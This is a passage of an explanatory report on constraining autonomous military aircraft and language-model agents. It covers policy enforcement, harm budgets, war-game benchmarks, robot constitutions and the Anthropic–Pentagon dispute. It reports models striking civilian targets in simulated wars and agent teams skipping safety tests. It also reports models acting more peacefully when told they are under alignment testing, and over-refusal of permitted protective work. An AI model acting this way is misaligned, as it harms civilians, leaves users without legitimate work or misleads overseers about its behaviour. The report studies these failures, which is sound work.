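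If two policies conflict, KAoS favors the one with higher priority, but also considers which is newer. It changes the other as little as possible. Suppose one policy lets C fly anywhere along the road, and a more important one keeps all aircraft away from the clinic. KAoS would trim the permission to exclude the road near the clinic. For a weapon, the designer should reserve the top priority for safety constraints. Otherwise, a later order could override one of them by accident.

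KAoS also defaults to restriction when information is missing. If an enforcer has no location for an action, it applies bans that cover only certain places and doesn't apply permissions that cover only certain places. This safeguard works only when the enforcer can detect that information is missing, so it doesn't protect against wrong information from an out-of-date map.

If an enforcer loses contact with the central directory, it keeps applying the policies it already has but receives no new ones. This works for the aircraft over the valley unless the captain needs to add a restriction.

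Requirements are harder to enforce than bans. An enforcer can stop C from entering an area, but it can't make C report an injured person. It can only notice afterwards that C hasn't done so, and try to fix the problem or reduce C's permissions. The early version that Uszok and colleagues describe didn't yet enforce requirements. It was also weak at reasoning about actions made up of smaller ones, which is a serious gap for a group whose individually permitted actions can be dangerous in combination.

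### Three acceptable risks that add up

Suppose the captain has left out the height bands so that A can look closely at people. A plans to fly low over the track, B plans to cross the fields at low altitude on its way to the bridge, and C plans to sound its siren at some cattle. Say each action has an expected harm of 0.3, mostly from people running or driving away in fright. Each aircraft has a limit of 0.4, so all three actions pass. But their total expected harm is 0.9, which exceeds the captain's limit of 0.5 for the whole group.

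The simplest remedy is to divide the group limit equally, giving each aircraft about 0.17. This needs no communication, but it blocks all three actions even though the group limit allows one of them.

A shared budget wastes less. One aircraft tracks it, and the others must reserve an amount before they act. If A reserves 0.3, only 0.2 is left, so B and C have to find safer plans. An aircraft that gets no reply must assume its request was denied, so the group does less than it safely could when communications fail.

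The captain can soften this by assigning unequal shares before take-off, such as 0.3 for C and 0.1 each for A and B, and letting the aircraft transfer them. When C transfers its share to A, it should subtract the amount before sending the message. If jamming then destroys the message, the share is lost and the group becomes more cautious. If C instead waited for A to confirm before subtracting, and the confirmation was lost, both aircraft could use the same share.

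The sum of the estimates is accurate only if each estimate takes the other actions into account. If A's low pass drives people off the track and into the field where C is about to move the cattle, the true total could be well above 0.9. The aircraft that keeps the total should therefore estimate the harm of the combined plan whenever actions happen close together. This kind of budget is suitable only for the side effects of flying and warning people, not for attacks.

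### Why the lowest harm estimate is usually too low

Giving a task to the aircraft that reports the lowest expected harm favours underestimates. An aircraft's estimate can be the lowest because it would do less harm or because it has underestimated the harm it would do.

As an illustration, suppose the true expected harm of a task is 1.0, whichever aircraft does it. Each aircraft's estimate is correct on average, but it has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.4. With *n* bidders, the average winning estimate is

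*1.0 − 0.4 × kₙ,*

where kₙ is how many standard deviations the lowest of *n* estimates falls below the true value on average. It is about 0.85 for three bidders and 1.54 for ten. Suppose the designer also forbids any task with an expected harm above 0.7, so that nobody should do this one.

| Bidders | Average winning estimate | Chance that the winning estimate is below the 0.7 limit |
|---|---|---|
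| 1 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.38 | 92% |

A larger group makes the check weaker, even though no aircraft is biased and the task is equally dangerous throughout.

The bidding can also favour the aircraft with the worst sensors. Suppose A and B make errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while C's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 because its weak camera can hardly see the people below. C would then win 47% of the time instead of a third, more often than either A or B, and its winning estimates would average about 0.33, making it look safer than the others.

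The group can still use the lowest estimate to pick a winner, but it should check the winner against the limit using a new estimate from new data. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, this estimate averages 1.0 again, and the forbidden task passes only 23% of the time. That is still too often for a serious danger, so the designer should also set the limit lower to allow for ordinary errors.

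A new estimate takes time and may need a message from another aircraft. If no reply comes, the winner can correct its own estimate by adding 0.34 when there were three bidders or 0.62 when there were ten. The winner may not know how many bids arrived, so it should assume the largest possible number. This makes it too cautious whenever jamming has kept some aircraft out of the bidding. The correction also requires knowing how large the errors usually are, which is hard to establish for an unfamiliar place.

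### One sighting that comes back as three

Suppose A's software flags one of the four people as a fighter and sends the flag to B and C. B and C each add the person to their list of threats and broadcast the list. A then has three reports, its own and one from each partner, all based on one picture.

With the detector from the earlier example of 1,000 people, one flag raises the probability that a person is a fighter from 5% to 50%. If A treats the three reports as independent, it multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 19 by 19 three times and gets 361 to 1, or 99.7%, even though no aircraft has collected new evidence since the first picture. A's estimate will keep rising if the messages keep circulating.

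Labelling every report with the original picture, the camera, the time and the software that interpreted it lets an aircraft count each picture once, however many times the report arrives. The labels are short, but they are lost if an aircraft saves radio time by merging several reports into one confidence score. The receiver can't separate the merged reports, so it should ignore the score, which may include its own sighting. This will sometimes discard independent evidence, for example when another aircraft has seen the object from the side and recognised a hoe or a rifle.

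In a larger network, a report can return by more routes. In 2026, British, American and Australian soldiers tested groups of drones together on Salisbury Plain in England. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), a British swarm sent its information to a British server, which immediately shared it with the American and Australian servers. If the receiving countries passed these reports on under their own names, one sighting could look like agreement among three allies.

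The countries also exchange the software that recognises objects. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) quotes a government scientist who praised the ability to retrain models in the field and quickly swap them with partners. Sharing models spreads improvements, but two countries' drones will probably make the same mistakes if they run the same model, even if each drone took its own picture.

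### What to accept from an allied machine

Suppose an allied aircraft, D, arrives over the valley while the link is down and offers to help. The three aircraft can read its messages but have no information about D's error rates or rules. If D labels someone "hostile", they can't determine how much certainty that label required, because even close allies set different standards for doubt about a target.

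Researchers explored a similar problem in the Coalition Agents Experiment (CoAX), in which software agents helped an imaginary international force plan its operations. *Coalition Agents Experiment* (Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues, 2002) describes a scenario in which a distrusted member, Gao, supplies false information to shift a planned operation to another area. KAoS kept each country's agents in a separate domain with its own policies.

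According to CoAX's *Coalition Agents eXperiment 6 Months Demonstration*, the first sign of the deception was conflicting information about a bridge's status. In the CoAX (2000) version, an administrator then blocked messages between Gao's agents and the planning software. The planners relied instead on a local source that sent updates less often but was more reliable. When a Gao agent later tried to overload the shared computers, a guard automatically cut that agent's resources.

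This demonstration was scripted, and its designers knew which partner was lying. It shows that a network can cut off a bad source quickly, but not that it can identify one. Errors from an honest ally with a poor camera would also be harder to notice than two contradictory reports about a bridge.

The aircraft don't have to decide whether D is trustworthy in general. They can accept a message more readily if acting on it makes them more careful:

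| What D sends | What the aircraft should do | What it costs if D is wrong or right |
|---|---|---|
| "Children in the field" | Keep clear at once, then look | If wrong, they avoid a safe area for a while |
| "Four hostile fighters by the pickup" | Take a closer look, but don't count the label towards using force | If right, they respond more slowly |
| A bid to watch the four people | Apply their own bars and estimate the harm themselves | If D's bid is accurate, they may turn down the best aircraft |
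| A message relaxing one of their constraints | Reject it | If a commander really sent it, they miss a lawful change |

Repeated false warnings could keep the aircraft away from the whole valley. The aircraft should therefore check D's warnings when they can and record how often D is right. A record of correct warnings still isn't evidence that D can recognise a fighter.

KAoS offers a sensible default for newcomers. In one application, agents that hadn't adapted to its policies typically got very limited permissions when dealing with agents that had. Under a similar rule, D could send reports and take unarmed jobs, but not give orders or hold the group's harm budget.

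Allies can do better if they agree on rules before a mission. The British Army says that getting three countries to agree on what a swarm may and may not do was a key part of the Salisbury Plain experiment, although its account doesn't list the rules. The safest joint rule is to permit an action only if every country's rules permit it. But because this combines every country's bans, the group may be unable to do something that each country thinks necessary. Software such as KAoS can find these conflicts before the mission, while people still have time to settle them.

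### Experiments with teams of language models

Two studies from late 2026 tested what happens when language-model agents that behave well alone work in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided a software project among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the comparison with five Anthropic models.

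In one project, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient. No program could meet both targets with the patients in the test, so each had to fall short on safety or cost. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

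Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. In a second project, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. How safely an agent worked alone was therefore a poor guide to how safely it worked in a team, and a good result on one team task didn't predict a good result on the other.

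Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Team members were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program and notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and attempts to fix, the single agent's average advantage across the models fell from 24 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. Another language model classified these behaviours from the transcripts. It had to quote evidence, but it also had access to each run's final score, which could have influenced its classifications. The same explanation fitted the news project less well.

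Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. This brought teams close to the single agent's level in almost every case, although one model still fell 8 points short on the news project. A similar combination worked best for teams writing business proposals with Claude Opus 4.1, an older model that showed a clear gap on that task.

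In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people and have to share something. Their 77 scenarios involved a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for software changes. They compared one coordinator acting for everybody with a team in which each person had a separate agent, testing up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

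The coordinator generally did better. With the computing budget, a team of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a coordinator using the same model achieved 64%. The team achieved only 7% when its agents had no way to exchange messages. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

Direct messages didn't always help. In the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams without direct messages booked urgent patients correctly more often than teams with them (81% versus 70%). In the group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, sometimes for safety reasons, such as needing to eat early because of medication. When an agent finalised the order or booking, it had been sent the request at least 94% of the time, but the message had entered the model's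 context only 47% to 67% of the time, so agents often acted while the message was still waiting.

Paliskara and colleagues reran the Opus 5 teams' failed orders and bookings with different safeguards. The teams honoured the request in 46% of cases when they simply tried again, and in 47% when only a team leader could finalise the order. The rate rose to 73% when software blocked the final step until the agent had read all its messages. Adding a leader clearly helped with the computing budget, however. A leader seems useful when nobody is setting priorities for the group, but not when the agent making the decision hasn't read its messages.

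These experiments had no enemy, no jamming and no weapons, so their percentages can't predict how often armed aircraft would fail. Aircraft that divide jobs with fixed bidding software wouldn't generate reasons to dismiss a problem, as a language model can. Paliskara and colleagues' agents served people with different wishes, so they were more like allied aircraft under separate commanders than like A, B and C.

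The underlying mistakes could still occur in the valley. If A watches the pickup, B inspects the bridge and C stays with the trucks, none of them is responsible for adding up the danger to the village. The captain could make A the safety lead, giving it the group's harm budget and the power to veto any action. A veto is safer than the power to change any agent's work, as in the study, because a faulty lead could only stop the others, not steer them into danger. If B and C lose contact with A, they can fall back on the fixed shares of the budget they received before take-off.

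B should also process every message it has received before taking a step it can't undo. Numbering the messages would let B detect that message 7 is missing between 6 and 8 and request it again. But if jamming blocks everything after message 6, B has no gap to detect. The aircraft therefore also need to send a short signal every few seconds, so that B waits if the signals stop.

### Trials of networked weapons

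Official accounts of weapons that coordinate in flight reveal a little about their limits. The most detailed come from Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme that modified guided bombs to share information and divide targets among themselves.

In the first test, in December 2020, mission planners loaded rules of engagement into two bombs before release. According to AFRL, the bombs were also limited to an approved list of "plays", each of which the group can switch on or off under conditions set in advance. The bombs detected a device that was jamming satellite navigation, determined from the rules that it wasn't the most important target, and together identified two others. But someone had loaded the wrong software, so the new target locations never reached the navigation system, and both bombs hit a "fail-safe target location" instead.

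The default worked after a fault that the planners hadn't intended to test. But a falling bomb can't lock its weapon and keep circling as B can, so its default has to be a place to land. People can make sure that place is empty on a test range, but in a war someone may have walked there since the planners chose it.

AFRL reports that engineers fixed the software before the second test, in February 2021. In that test, four bombs found a target that appeared during the flight, followed their preset rules and assigned themselves to several targets. In the third test, in May 2021, a ground station sent six bombs a new high-priority target (AFRL, 2021). A link like that could in principle also carry an order to call off an attack, but AFRL mentions only the new target. AFRL describes no fail-safe behaviour in its account of either test.

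AFRL calls the bombs semi-autonomous because they follow preset rules and use only approved plays. Those limits don't make a weapon semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because it can follow strict rules and still choose its own targets. The three accounts describe target priorities and permitted behaviours, but none mentions a limit on the civilian harm the bombs might cause as a group.

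## Constraining agents built on language models

Weld and Etzioni's planner could follow a rule only after a designer had translated it into logic. An agent built on a large language model can take its goals and rules in ordinary words, such as "keep the trucks safe without frightening the villagers". Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that roboticists in 2009 thought it was impossible to build Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

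An agent that can interpret words can apply a rule to cases nobody listed. The older planner might cut the power to a clinic if its designer hadn't listed the effect on the ventilators. A language model can probably infer that effect from what its training text says about hospitals.

A designer can't prove that a language model will follow a safety rule. Ordinary software that checks whether a point lies inside a boundary gives the same answer every time. A language model's answer can change with the wording of the rule or the order of the reports. It can even change when the input stays the same, because these models usually choose words partly at random. The model also interprets the goal, so its interpretation partly determines what the task is and, as Davidovic argues, when to consult a person.

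### Four places for a constraint

A designer can put a constraint into a language model's training, its written instructions, the tools it can use, or a separate checker that examines what the model proposes.

| Place | Example | What it can guarantee | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers reward the model for sparing people who surrender | Nothing in any single case, though it makes good behaviour more likely | The scene differs too much from the training examples |
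| Written instructions | The captain's orders go at the start of everything the model reads | That the model receives the rule | The model misreads the rule or gives more weight to something else |
| Tools | The model has no command that unlocks the weapon | That the model can't fire, whatever it concludes | The model does harm with a tool it needs for its job |
| Separate checker | A second program examines each proposed action | That no action skips the check, if there is no way round it | The checker makes a mistake, perhaps the same one as the model |

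Limiting the tools gives the firmest guarantee because the limits hold whatever the model outputs. It is the right way to constrain B's weapon, but it works less well for aircraft A, whose most dangerous outputs are its written reports. A's model would report the four people by the pickup as a "probable ambush" with the same tool it needs for every other report. The designer could give A a fixed form with spaces for the position, the number of people and a picture, but none for the people's intentions. The model could still miscount the people or pick a misleading picture.

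The checker can be ordinary software, like the runtime monitors on aircraft, or another language model. A language model can judge things that ordinary software can't, such as whether a loudspeaker warning sounds like a threat, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

Whatever the tools and the checker can't control depends on the model's training and instructions, so it matters how well those work in a war.

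### A simulated war between six countries

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three publicly available models choose targets: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The published prompts instructed the models to treat their decisions as if they would affect real lives, but didn't mention the law of war. The study therefore mostly tested what the models had learned in training.

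In the simulated crisis, a country called Oceana attacks its neighbour Eastland with missiles and aircraft, causing more than 400 casualties on the first day, and lands troops on the coast. Eastland's powerful ally Paxon has to decide whether to intervene. Two other countries step up their patrols, and a third tries to mediate.

In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 days. Every day each country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from peace talks to air strikes. A language model summarised the effects at the end of each day. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each model, setting ten runs each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

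Half of the 30 actions were strikes. Five were on military targets, five on dual-use targets (those with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations), and five on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian targets as apparent breaches of the rule of distinction, and strikes on dual-use targets as a grey area because they can be lawful.

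To measure how much civilian harm the models tolerated, Drinkall gave every civilian and dual-use target a casualty score. This was the average number of civilians killed in three especially deadly attacks on that type of target between 2015 and 2024. A bridge scored 5 and a residential area 221.

| Result | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | 67% | About a third | 17% |
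| Strikes on civilian targets per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Chance of a civilian strike on any one day, days 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Chance of a civilian strike on any one day, days 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Average casualty score per strike, days 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty score per strike, days 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

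The casualty scores are averages over civilian and dual-use strikes only. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. Because each type of target has a fixed score, the increase means the models shifted toward targets with higher scores as the war continued. One possible reason is that each day's prompt included the history of earlier attacks, which may have made further attacks seem normal.

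The region made little difference to how often the models struck civilian targets. The choice of model mattered more, although only the gap between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant for the number of civilian strikes.

Strikes on civilians were a small share of the models' actions. Six countries taking three actions a day for 14 days would take 252 actions, so Llama's 3.47 strikes are about 1.4% of the maximum. That rate is still a failure for a safety constraint. The models were also given a clear description of the target, since the list described the strike on a refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm".

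The percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would attack civilians on a real battlefield. Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more violent because half the actions on their list were strikes. The models were not compared with human players, who also sometimes do terrible things in war games. They acted as national leaders choosing from a list, whereas aircraft B would have to interpret pictures of people it can't identify.

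The casualty scores are also rough. They don't account for warnings or the time of day, and strikes on military targets have no score, even though they can kill bystanders. One of the study's two lists of civilian targets includes a commercial airport where the other has a school, and the refugee camp scores 86 in one and 64 in the other. These problems make the exact scores less reliable but don't affect the main finding that general training didn't stop any of the three models from choosing civilian targets.

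### Tests of newer models in 2026

Newer models follow the law better when asked for a plan, but they still break it. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with country and place names removed. Each model had to propose a course of action. Military lawyers wrote checklists of the legal constraints in each scenario, and three language models used them to grade the answers.

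| Model | Legal constraints respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Three large open-weight models | 75.6–82.2% | 2.9–5.1% |
| Three small models | 31.0–38.5% | 0.7–1.5% |

The best models mostly failed in difficult cases, such as judging proportionality when an attack served several aims. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

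The small models' results matter most for the three aircraft, because the large models run in data centres and an aircraft that has lost its link can use only what fits on board. On the powerful laptop that Li and colleagues used, the small models took about half a minute per decision. Storing a model's numbers less precisely makes it smaller and faster, but even strong compression cut the time only to between 17 and 20 seconds. It also reduced the models' compliance with the law more than their tactical skill. Llama 3.2's legal score fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, a drop of about three quarters, while its tactical score fell by about two fifths. A designer who has tested the full model therefore has to test it again after compressing it to fit the aircraft. Two of the three small models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

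Missing and contradictory information also led to worse decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for the tactical quality of its decisions when it had the full scenarios. Its score fell to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of the sentences in each scenario, and to 0.52 when they removed 60%. Replacing 40% of the facts with conflicting reports lowered the score further, to 0.48. The models generally didn't become more cautious or ask for clarification. They tended to pick one report and ignore the other, or to compare troop numbers if those were the only facts left. An aircraft in the valley should respond to doubt by being more cautious or asking for clarification, so its designer can't leave that response to the model.

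In the five models that could reason before answering, asking them to do so raised legal compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest instructing a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. This requires almost no extra work, but the model can still list the wrong constraints.

The graders included GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so both models helped grade their own answers. In a sample of 27 scenarios, five models using the lawyers' checklists matched human experts' judgements 89% of the time on average. The gap between large and small models is far too wide to be the result of grading errors, but the order of the top three could easily be wrong.

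A model can also know the law without applying it well. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on military doctrine, includes a question about an attack expected to kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer only restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so a model can answer correctly without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

A single sentence in the prompt can change how a model behaves. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 current models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The descriptions varied in the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half of the prompts began with "You are tested for alignment with human values."

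With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Their apparent priorities also changed. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' answers without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models' answers with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

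Chupilkin doesn't conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, and deciding whether to start a war is very different from watching a pickup truck. But the experiment shows how much an instruction can change a model's behavior. A designer shouldn't rely on instructions alone, because if one sentence about human values can make a model more peaceful, a sentence in a frightened soldier's message might make it more aggressive.

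### Constitutions for robots

More thorough instructions might work better. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a way to produce "constitutions" for robots, which are lists of rules in ordinary language that the model reads before each task. They generated the rules from examples of danger because people writing rules by hand tend to miss unusual situations.

The process starts with a picture from a robot's camera in an ordinary home or office. A model suggests a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edits the picture to match. The model then gives the robot a role and writes good, bad and neutral instructions for it, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. Other examples come from hospital injury reports. The software combines these rules into constitutions of different lengths.

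It can then amend a constitution automatically, partly by considering how a rule would work in different circumstances. For example, a robot shouldn't pick up a chainsaw while clearing a dinner table, but may need to when demolishing a wooden structure. Amending one generated constitution raised its agreement with human judgement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

Agreement measures how closely the model's answers matched people's votes on whether instructions were undesirable. The examples form the ASIMOV benchmark, which contains almost three million instructions, 1,140 of them with human labels. With the best generated constitution, the model reached 84.3% agreement, higher than with the human-written constitutions or with none.

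That still leaves disagreement in about one case in six. A single agreement figure also gives the same weight to a robot being too careful and a robot hurting somebody. The designer of an armed aircraft would need to know how often each kind of error happens.

A very short constitution relies on the model already having good judgement. Sermanet and colleagues found that long, detailed ones held up better when the model had been made to oppose the rules, but too many specific rules can fit unfamiliar situations badly. People can read and change a constitution of either length, which is an advantage over a constraint hidden in a model's training. The captain could read A's constitution before take-off and strike out a rule that doesn't suit the valley.

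However, the benchmark's scenes of daily life leave out most of what makes the valley difficult. Any injury in a kitchen is a bad result, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would apply proportionality correctly. The scenes also don't include people who are shooting or pretending to be someone else. The text often states who is present, such as "a young child", whereas the aircraft have to work that out from a picture taken at a distance.

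The same method could produce scenes of farmers with tools, wounded soldiers and people surrendering. The human vote would be harder to organise, because villagers, truck drivers and soldiers would probably disagree about how close an armed aircraft should come. A majority also can't make an unlawful attack lawful, so military lawyers would have to label the legal questions. The people at risk could help decide how cautious the aircraft should be beyond what the law requires.

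### Models that refuse too much

A model can also fail by refusing work that would protect people. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and a safeguard designed for the general public made it refuse some of the agency's prompts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the incident and says that Anthropic, Claude's developer, worked with the government to fix the problem.

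In the study by Li and colleagues, models didn't seem to refuse for consistent reasons. GPT-5.4 Pro refused about 25 of the 136 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 11, yet Claude followed the law more often when it answered. All three closed models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. The researchers had removed the country names, so the models may have recognised the conflict from other details, and refusals that depend on which war a scenario resembles don't protect civilians in other wars.

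These figures don't show how many refusals were mistakes, because some of the scenarios invited unlawful attacks, and declining to plan one can be right. To measure excessive refusal, a tester would need a separate set of clearly lawful tasks, including protective ones.

In the valley, A's model might refuse to describe four people near a weapon because the request looks like help with targeting. The soldiers in the trucks would know less about who is there, and might be more likely to shoot. C's model might refuse to write a warning because warnings mention force. Retraining the models to refuse less could fix both problems, but could also make them more willing to help with an attack.

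A safer remedy is to have protective tasks go ahead even if the model refuses them. If A's model refuses or takes too long, ordinary software can send the picture without a description. C can carry recorded warnings in the local language. The weapon, however, stays locked if the model refuses or fails to answer.

### What AI developers forbid

Companies that sell language models also limit how customers may use them, though these limits have loosened for military customers. According to Drinkall, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all dropped their bans on military use by 2025. Anthropic allowed many military uses but kept two restrictions, which led to a public dispute with the US Defense Department in 2026.

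US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the defence department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but refused to drop those two prohibitions.

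On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. On 3 March Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk to national security. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, later wrote that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted this decision. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems.

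Anthropic's main reason for limiting Claude's use in weapons was technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He said the limits were based on knowledge of how the models fail, accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The company also argued that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

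The government was mainly concerned with who makes military decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted by MeriTalk). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, added that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman also said it did not want to develop what Anthropic feared, autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

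Anthropic could be right that the model isn't ready, and the government could also be right that a supplier shouldn't decide when it is. The test results support caution, since even the best model in the study by Li and colleagues broke about one legal constraint in twelve. But the department's own testers could find that the model isn't ready even if the contract had no such clause. The clause matters most if the testers approve the model too early or if someone overrules their objections.

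The courts have disagreed, partly because Hegseth made the two designations under different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

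Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case.

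### Whom a contract constrains

The San Francisco court found that the restriction on the Defense Department was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores.

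The clause therefore constrained the buyer, not the agent. If someone had connected Claude Gov to aircraft B and given it a command for firing, the contract wouldn't have locked the weapon. Anthropic could have objected or sued if it had found out, which is unlikely when the work is secret.

A contract clause that limits the buyer can still prevent harm, because engineers and lawyers who know about it may never connect the model to a weapon. But the protection ends if the buyer switches to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The buyer can also download an open-weight model, retrain it and run it without any supplier monitoring its use.

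A clause's wording also leaves gaps. Suppose A's model labels the four people as attackers and the captain, with the link restored, approves a strike within seconds. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare might not apply because a person made the final decision, even though the model's label largely determined the result.

The appeals court's concern about models shutting down has more to do with training than with the contract. The government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings people can't inspect, and Anthropic had no way to access the department's systems to switch it off. A model may still refuse a task because of its training, as the disease-control agency discovered, and deleting the clause wouldn't change that training. A military buyer worried about refusals would have to test for them and plan how to handle them.

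Whoever builds the aircraft would have to engineer the clause into a constraint on B. They could leave the firing command out of the model's tools and have separate software keep the weapon locked unless a person currently approves its use. The supplier could make this a condition of sale, but it would need access to the finished aircraft to confirm that the buyer had complied.

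## Testing, approving and monitoring the agent

Someone with access to the finished aircraft could cut the link and see whether B's weapon locks, because the captain's orders state what the weapon should do when the link fails. Verification shows that a system meets its written specification, while validation shows that the specification and the system serve their purpose in real conditions. Software that follows its map exactly passes verification, but the aircraft fails validation if the map puts the clinic in the wrong place.

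Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a program from their own work that controlled the lights in a house and could tell people to leave. It followed the principle of double effect, a rule from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad results, which forbids using a bad result as the means to a good one. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. They then modelled a fire at night, when people needed the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on counted as a bad result and was the means of saving everyone, so the program refused to evacuate the house.

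The program had applied the rule exactly as written, but the researchers had described the lights incorrectly. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the mistake, even in a plain-language version. They conclude that approval by the people affected isn't enough, and recommend also testing the rules on scenarios with a known right answer, such as a fire, where the agent should always evacuate. The captain could test the convoy's orders in the same way, for example by checking that B never fires at someone with raised hands.

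### What a proof covers

Testing covers only some of the situations an agent might meet, while a proof can cover every situation in a model. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proved that an agent controlling an uncrewed aircraft picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". They explain the method in an earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*.

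The designer ranks possible harms by how serious they are. If the aircraft's normal plans fail, a separate planner suggests new ones and labels each with the harms it risks. The agent picks the plan whose worst harm is least serious. If two plans tie, it prefers the one with fewer harms. In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. The agent turns left, which risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights, because turning right risks hitting a member of staff and going straight on risks hitting an aircraft with people on board.

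The researchers ran the proof on another scenario, in which a second aircraft approaches head-on and the normal plan, turning right, doesn't help. A model checker searched every order in which the remaining plans could succeed or fail. It confirmed that whenever the agent chose a plan that risked some harm, every untried plan risked a harm at least as serious. The search covered 54 states and took less than half a minute for each property.

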